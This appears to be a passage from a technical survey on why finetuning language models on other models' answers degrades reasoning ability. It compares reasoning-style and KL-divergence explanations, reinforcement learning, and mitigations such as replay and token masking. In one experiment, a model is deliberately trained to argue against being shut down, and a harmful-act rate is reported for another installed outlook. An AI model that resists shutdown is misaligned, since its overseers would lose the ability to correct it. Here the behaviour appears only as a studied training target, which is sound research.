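In May 2026, researchers measured this damage using training data almost unrelated to the tests. They used LoRA to train several student models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, then tested each student on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems. The loss varied greatly with the choice of student and teacher. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on harder problems. Alpaca includes a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them made no difference.

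The team considered four possible explanations.

Qwen models got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, though both are stronger models. Across all the teacher-student pairs, a fitted line predicted a substantial loss even when the teacher was as capable as the student. These results suggest that weak teachers don't fully explain the loss, although a student may still infer a teacher's ability from its answers and imitate that level.

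The perplexity of the teacher's answers under the student model was only weakly related to how much general ability the student lost, although training on improbable answers might push its weights in erratic directions. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm.

If training only disturbed the weights at random, the student should get worse in every context. To test this, the team labelled half the prompts "mode A" and paired them with the student's own answers, then labelled the other half "mode B" and paired them with the teacher's answers. The trained student did badly on mathematics in mode B but not in mode A, so it still had its mathematical ability.

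**An unfamiliar reasoning style.** A model's reasoning style is how it usually works through a problem, such as how it divides the problem into steps, checks its work and lays out formulas. Qwen models usually write mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, but they stopped after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely uses either in conversation. The Qwen models had learned to solve problems in their own style through reinforcement learning, so they may reason less well in another model's style.

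### Evidence for the reasoning-style explanation

The team favoured the last explanation and gave five pieces of evidence for it, which they considered weak individually but convincing together. Two are recovery tests, covered below. Another is the number lists, which contain no reasoning for the student to imitate.

The team also trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on a teacher's answers with the reasoning mode off, then turned it on for the tests. These models lost less ability, as expected if the damage comes from changes to the reasoning itself.

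The remaining evidence comes from inoculation prompting, prompting for an unwanted trait during training so that the model is less likely to learn it. The team put ten of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for the tests. This reduced the damage in the largest Qwen model and in DeepSeek-V3.1, but helped less with Llama-3.3-70B and the smallest Qwen. Ten answers from a Qwen model never helped, so the examples had to come from the teacher.

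In a further experiment, the team told models to talk like pirates, collected their answers, and trained the same models on them without the instruction. The models lost little or no ability except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate speech. An odd tone is therefore fairly harmless when the model writes the answers itself. The differences in style that cause damage seem to be in deeper habits of problem solving, which talking like a pirate doesn't change.

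### Suppressed ability and lost ability

An ability is suppressed if the model still has it but no longer uses it by default. It is lost if the model would have to learn it again. Both can produce the same low benchmark score, so telling them apart requires a further test.

**Brief training on the model's earlier answers.** The team took students that had trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and briefly trained them on answers the students had written before that training. The prompts were generic and did not resemble the mathematics tests. The students usually regained their original performance quickly. A few answers to generic prompts could not have taught them olympiad mathematics from scratch, so this is strong evidence that their ability had been suppressed. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* found that about 320 such answers were enough in a related set-up.

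**Starting a reply in the old style.** The team gave a damaged Qwen model the opening of a solution written by the original Qwen. As the opening got longer, the damaged model's score rose much faster than the scores of Llama models given the same openings. The comparison with Llama matters because a good opening already solves part of the problem, which would help any model.

**Repeated sampling.** If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is

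1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose training reduces p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 0.5 to 0.2. The gap is 30 points with one attempt but less than three with sixteen, because the damaged model succeeds at least once 97% of the time. If p has fallen to zero, more attempts never help. The team gave Qwen3-30B up to 64 attempts at the olympiad problems, and the gap between the damaged and original models narrowed but did not close. The narrowing is weaker evidence, because it happens whenever p stays above zero, even if the model has become much less reliable.

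Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored ability in some models but not consistently, though the team thought better settings might have helped. With full finetuning, the Qwen students still did well in mode A and recovered fully after training on their own answers, but Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes and recovered only partly. It may have struggled to distinguish Llama-3.1-8B's answers from its own, but this doesn't explain why the problem appeared only with full finetuning.

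The most useful test for a damaged model is to train a copy of it on a few hundred of the starting model's answers to unrelated prompts. If the copy's score recovers, the ability was suppressed. The copy may not be a usable replacement, because this training can also erase the installed behaviour, as the section on staged training described.

### The same answers rewritten by two models

A teacher's answers usually differ from a student's in content as well as style. De la Fuente and Conmy tried to hold the content constant when they trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare or to argue against being shut down. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 first answered a set of prompts, such as whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it. Either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B then rewrote those answers to make the reasons for the behaviour more explicit.

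The student kept more of its GPQA accuracy after training on its own rewrites, but it learned both behaviours less strongly. The same pattern appeared when Qwen, instead of GPT-4.1, had written the first answers.

They repeated the test with two more rewriters to find out whether it mattered how strong the teacher was or how much it differed from the student. These were Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the student's own family.

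| Who rewrote the answers | GPQA after training, % |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, the student | 67.2 (welfare), 68.9 (shutdown) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5 (welfare), 69.4 (shutdown) |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 to 60.4 |
| No training | 72.7 to 74.2 |

Training on the larger Qwen's rewrites lowered GPQA scores no more than training on the student's own, while rewrites from the two outside models lowered them much more. The losses grew as the rewrites became less probable under the student model. Even the student's own rewrites lowered scores by roughly four to seven points.

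Training on the larger Qwen's rewrites had mixed effects on behaviour. It gave a welfare score of 1.65 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 2.03 for GPT-4.1's rewrites. For resisting shutdown, the larger Qwen's rewrites worked about as well as the student's own.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The models showed the behaviours to different degrees, so part of the GPQA gap may arise because models that learned more also lost more general ability. The damage may also be specific to some tests, since the MMLU and MATH checks described in the section on measuring ability did not show the same gap. If the reasoning-style explanation were right, we would expect a gap on MATH as well, so the lack of one is some evidence against that explanation.

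### When a model's own answers do harm

Finetuning a model on its own answers can also damage it if it wrote them using information it will not have later. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, finetuned a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 of its own correct answers to mathematics problems. In one version the model had solved the problems unaided, and in the other it had a correct solution in its prompt.

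| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| Written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

The unaided answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000. In a separate sample of 100 difficult problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per unaided answer but only 9 times when it could see the full solution. Kim and colleagues argue that the guided answers taught the model to reason with a confidence that was justified only when it could see the solution. It then expressed fewer doubts and had less chance to catch its mistakes. Because the guided answers were also much shorter, this experiment alone can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of writing less.

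*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* has a similar result for coding. Training Qwen3-8B on answers it wrote after seeing a teacher's answer lowered its score on a hard coding test from 18.8% to 14.2%. When it instead wrote five unaided answers to each question and trained on the one the teacher chose as best, it scored 18.3%.

These results fit the reasoning-style explanation and refine it. Showing a model the solution changes how it works through a problem, while telling it to talk like a pirate mostly doesn't. Anyone generating on-model data should therefore avoid hints that replace the model's own reasoning.

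### KL divergence

Another line of research describes the damage by how far training moves a model's output probabilities. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which the section on one-run training introduced briefly. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same possible answers y, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

Suppose a starting model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and after finetuning it gives each answer half the time. With the starting model as P, the divergence is

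0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The divergence is 0.51 with the finetuned model as P, so the order matters. In this setting, researchers call the divergence the forward KL when the starting model is P and the reverse KL when the finetuned model is P. If the finetuned model always answered "yes", the forward KL would be infinite, because the starting model sometimes gives a different answer. The reverse KL would be only ln(1/0.9), or 0.11.

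### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Supervised finetuning usually trains on fixed answers, while in reinforcement learning the model writes new ones as it trains. Data are on-policy if the current version of the model wrote them. An answer that the model wrote before training is on-model, but it becomes less on-policy as training changes the model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used reinforcement learning or supervised finetuning (SFT) to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They trained dozens of models with each method, using similar ranges of learning rates, and compared the methods' best trade-off curves between the new task and six other benchmarks. As the models trained with reinforcement learning got better at the new task, their average on the other benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models lost much more for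 the same gain, especially in mathematics, where their training answers came from DeepSeek-R1.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. In the digit task, any even digit was a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so the pictures could be labelled in many equally good ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

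A curve fitted to the forward KL on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

They then chose digit labels that were always correct but as close as possible to the starting network's choices. SFT on these labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. So SFT does not have to forget more than reinforcement learning if it trains on suitable answers.

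#### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose a starting model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning can discard C and share its probability between A and B in proportion, giving A 75% and B 25%. The reverse KL from the starting model is then ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. If a teacher always answers B, SFT on its answers moves all the probability to B, and the reverse KL is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Both trained models are always correct, but the SFT model has moved much further from the starting model.

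Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores converges to whichever fully correct model has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting model. These assumptions do not hold exactly for neural networks, so the proof explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result of a particular run.

Reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, which SFT doesn't, but the source of the answers mattered more for preserving ability. On the chemistry task, a version that only encouraged correct answers preserved ability about as well as the full method. Training on both good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

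### Fresh answers in each pass

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen chat models. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer MMLU questions or solve Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss means other abilities improved slightly.

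| Model and new task | SFT: gained / lost elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gained / lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

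They also tried SFT on correct answers that the student had written before training, but this did not reliably prevent forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 6.9 points after training on its own answers to instructions, compared with 26.2 on the larger model's answers. But on MMLU it lost 34.6 points with its own answers and 28.9 with the larger model's.

Having the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts did help. In tests on two Qwen models, this taught the new task at least about as well as ordinary SFT and caused little or no forgetting. One likely reason is that the answers stay close to what the model would currently write. Fresh answers also avoid repetition, which Sheikh found could make a skill fragile.

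Some of the advantage of reinforcement learning may come from poor settings for SFT. Chen and colleagues trained their small models at a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁴, and at a lower rate the models forgot less but also learned less. Joshi and colleagues, who started from the same rate with Llama-3.2-1B, avoided most of the forgetting with gentler settings. Short runs may also exaggerate the drop in general ability, since *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports that performance on other subjects can fall early in training and recover later. Among published models, Harmon and colleagues found similar amounts of forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning.

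### Whether the two explanations agree

The KL and reasoning-style explanations are broadly compatible. A teacher with different habits makes many choices that the student would rarely make, so imitating it produces a large KL divergence. Under both explanations, training on the student's own unaided answers should be safer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* likewise found that the key to carrying a model's reasoning over to other subjects was on-policy training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning.

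The two explanations differ on which changes do the damage. KL divergence counts every change in a model's output probabilities, while the reasoning-style explanation concerns only changes that alter how the model solves problems. The number lists may be a counterexample to a simple KL rule, since they were more surprising to the student than chat answers but did less harm. But the May 2026 team measured only the perplexity of the data, not how far each model moved during training, so this result doesn't settle the question. De la Fuente and Conmy found that more surprising answers did more damage, but they compared rewrites of the same answers. Surprise may predict damage well among versions of one dataset but poorly across different kinds of data.

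Chen and colleagues found that KL predicted forgetting less well than it had in *RL's Razor*, with a correlation of 0.52 across their smaller models, methods and tasks. Llama-3.2-1B's MMLU result contradicted the expected pattern, since the model moved further in KL when trained on the larger model's answers but forgot less. Combining different tasks probably explains part of the weak correlation. After SFT, the divergences ranged from 796 to 1,255 for Countdown and from 3 to 62 for the other two tasks, although the losses were similar in size.

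That same MMLU result is also hard to explain by reasoning style, since a model that trains on its own answers should keep its own style. A high learning rate or repeated answers could have caused the damage instead. Neither explanation covers every kind of loss. Four of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* are mainly multiple-choice tests, where a change of reasoning style should matter less. KL divergence can't show whether an ability is suppressed or lost, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger KL shift on a new task disrupts earlier abilities.

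### Practical options

The safest source of answers is the student itself, if it can produce the behaviour. A trainer can instruct the student to show the behaviour, then train it on the resulting answers with the instruction removed, as in the pirate experiment. If the student needs a better example, it can rewrite a teacher's answers, though this may weaken the behaviour.

When training takes several passes, the current model can write new answers before each pass. The trainer must keep the instruction or the teacher's example in the prompt while the model writes, and check that the answers still show the behaviour. This takes more compute than reusing one dataset but less than full reinforcement learning, which generates answers at every step. Reinforcement learning also requires that the model already show the behaviour occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

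A teacher from the student's own family is worth trying when the student writes poor answers, though the only evidence for this is the rewriting test with Qwen3.6-27B. In *Retaining by Doing*, Llama-3.3-70B was a teacher from the same family as Llama-3.1-8B, yet the Llama student lost more than the Qwen student on all three tasks. Models in the same family may still differ in style, so it is better to measure the probability the student assigns to the teacher's answers.

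The teacher and student can also write each answer together. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* introduces a method in which the student writes the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the steps that solve the problem. The two models take turns in spans of up to 20 tokens, and two small models cut each span where it changes from one kind of text to the other. With GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, training on the joint answers raised Qwen3-8B's score on one coding benchmark from 55.1% to 62.9%, while training on the teacher's answers alone lowered it to 41.3%. Its GPQA score fell by 0.8 points with the joint answers and by 4.4 points with the teacher's. The method suits teaching a skill, but it is unclear how well it would install an unusual behaviour.

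If the teacher's answers must stay as they are, the trainer can mask the tokens to which the starting model assigns the lowest probability. The trainer excludes the least probable 5% from the loss, so the student still reads those tokens as context but does not learn to produce them. De la Fuente and Conmy tried this with the philosophical outlook described in the section on one-run training.

| Training answers for Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Harmful-act rate |
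|---|---|---|
| Claude's | 0.480 | 0.018–0.027 |
| Claude's, 5% of tokens masked | 0.633 | 0.043 |
| Qwen's own, written from the same outlook | 0.606 | 0.121 |
| Claude's, mixed with replay | 0.687 | 0.040 |
| Claude's, masked and mixed with replay | 0.657 | 0.140 |

Masking the most surprising tokens recovered about 70% of the lost GPQA accuracy and kept most of the behaviour, though those tokens might be expected to carry it. Under full finetuning, masking recovered only about 31%. De la Fuente and Conmy did not measure all these models in one session, so small differences in the table are unreliable. Still, mixing in replay gave better results than having Qwen write the behaviour examples, on both measures and with every seed. Adding masking to replay weakened the behaviour without improving GPQA, so a trainer who can use replay has little reason to mask tokens as well.
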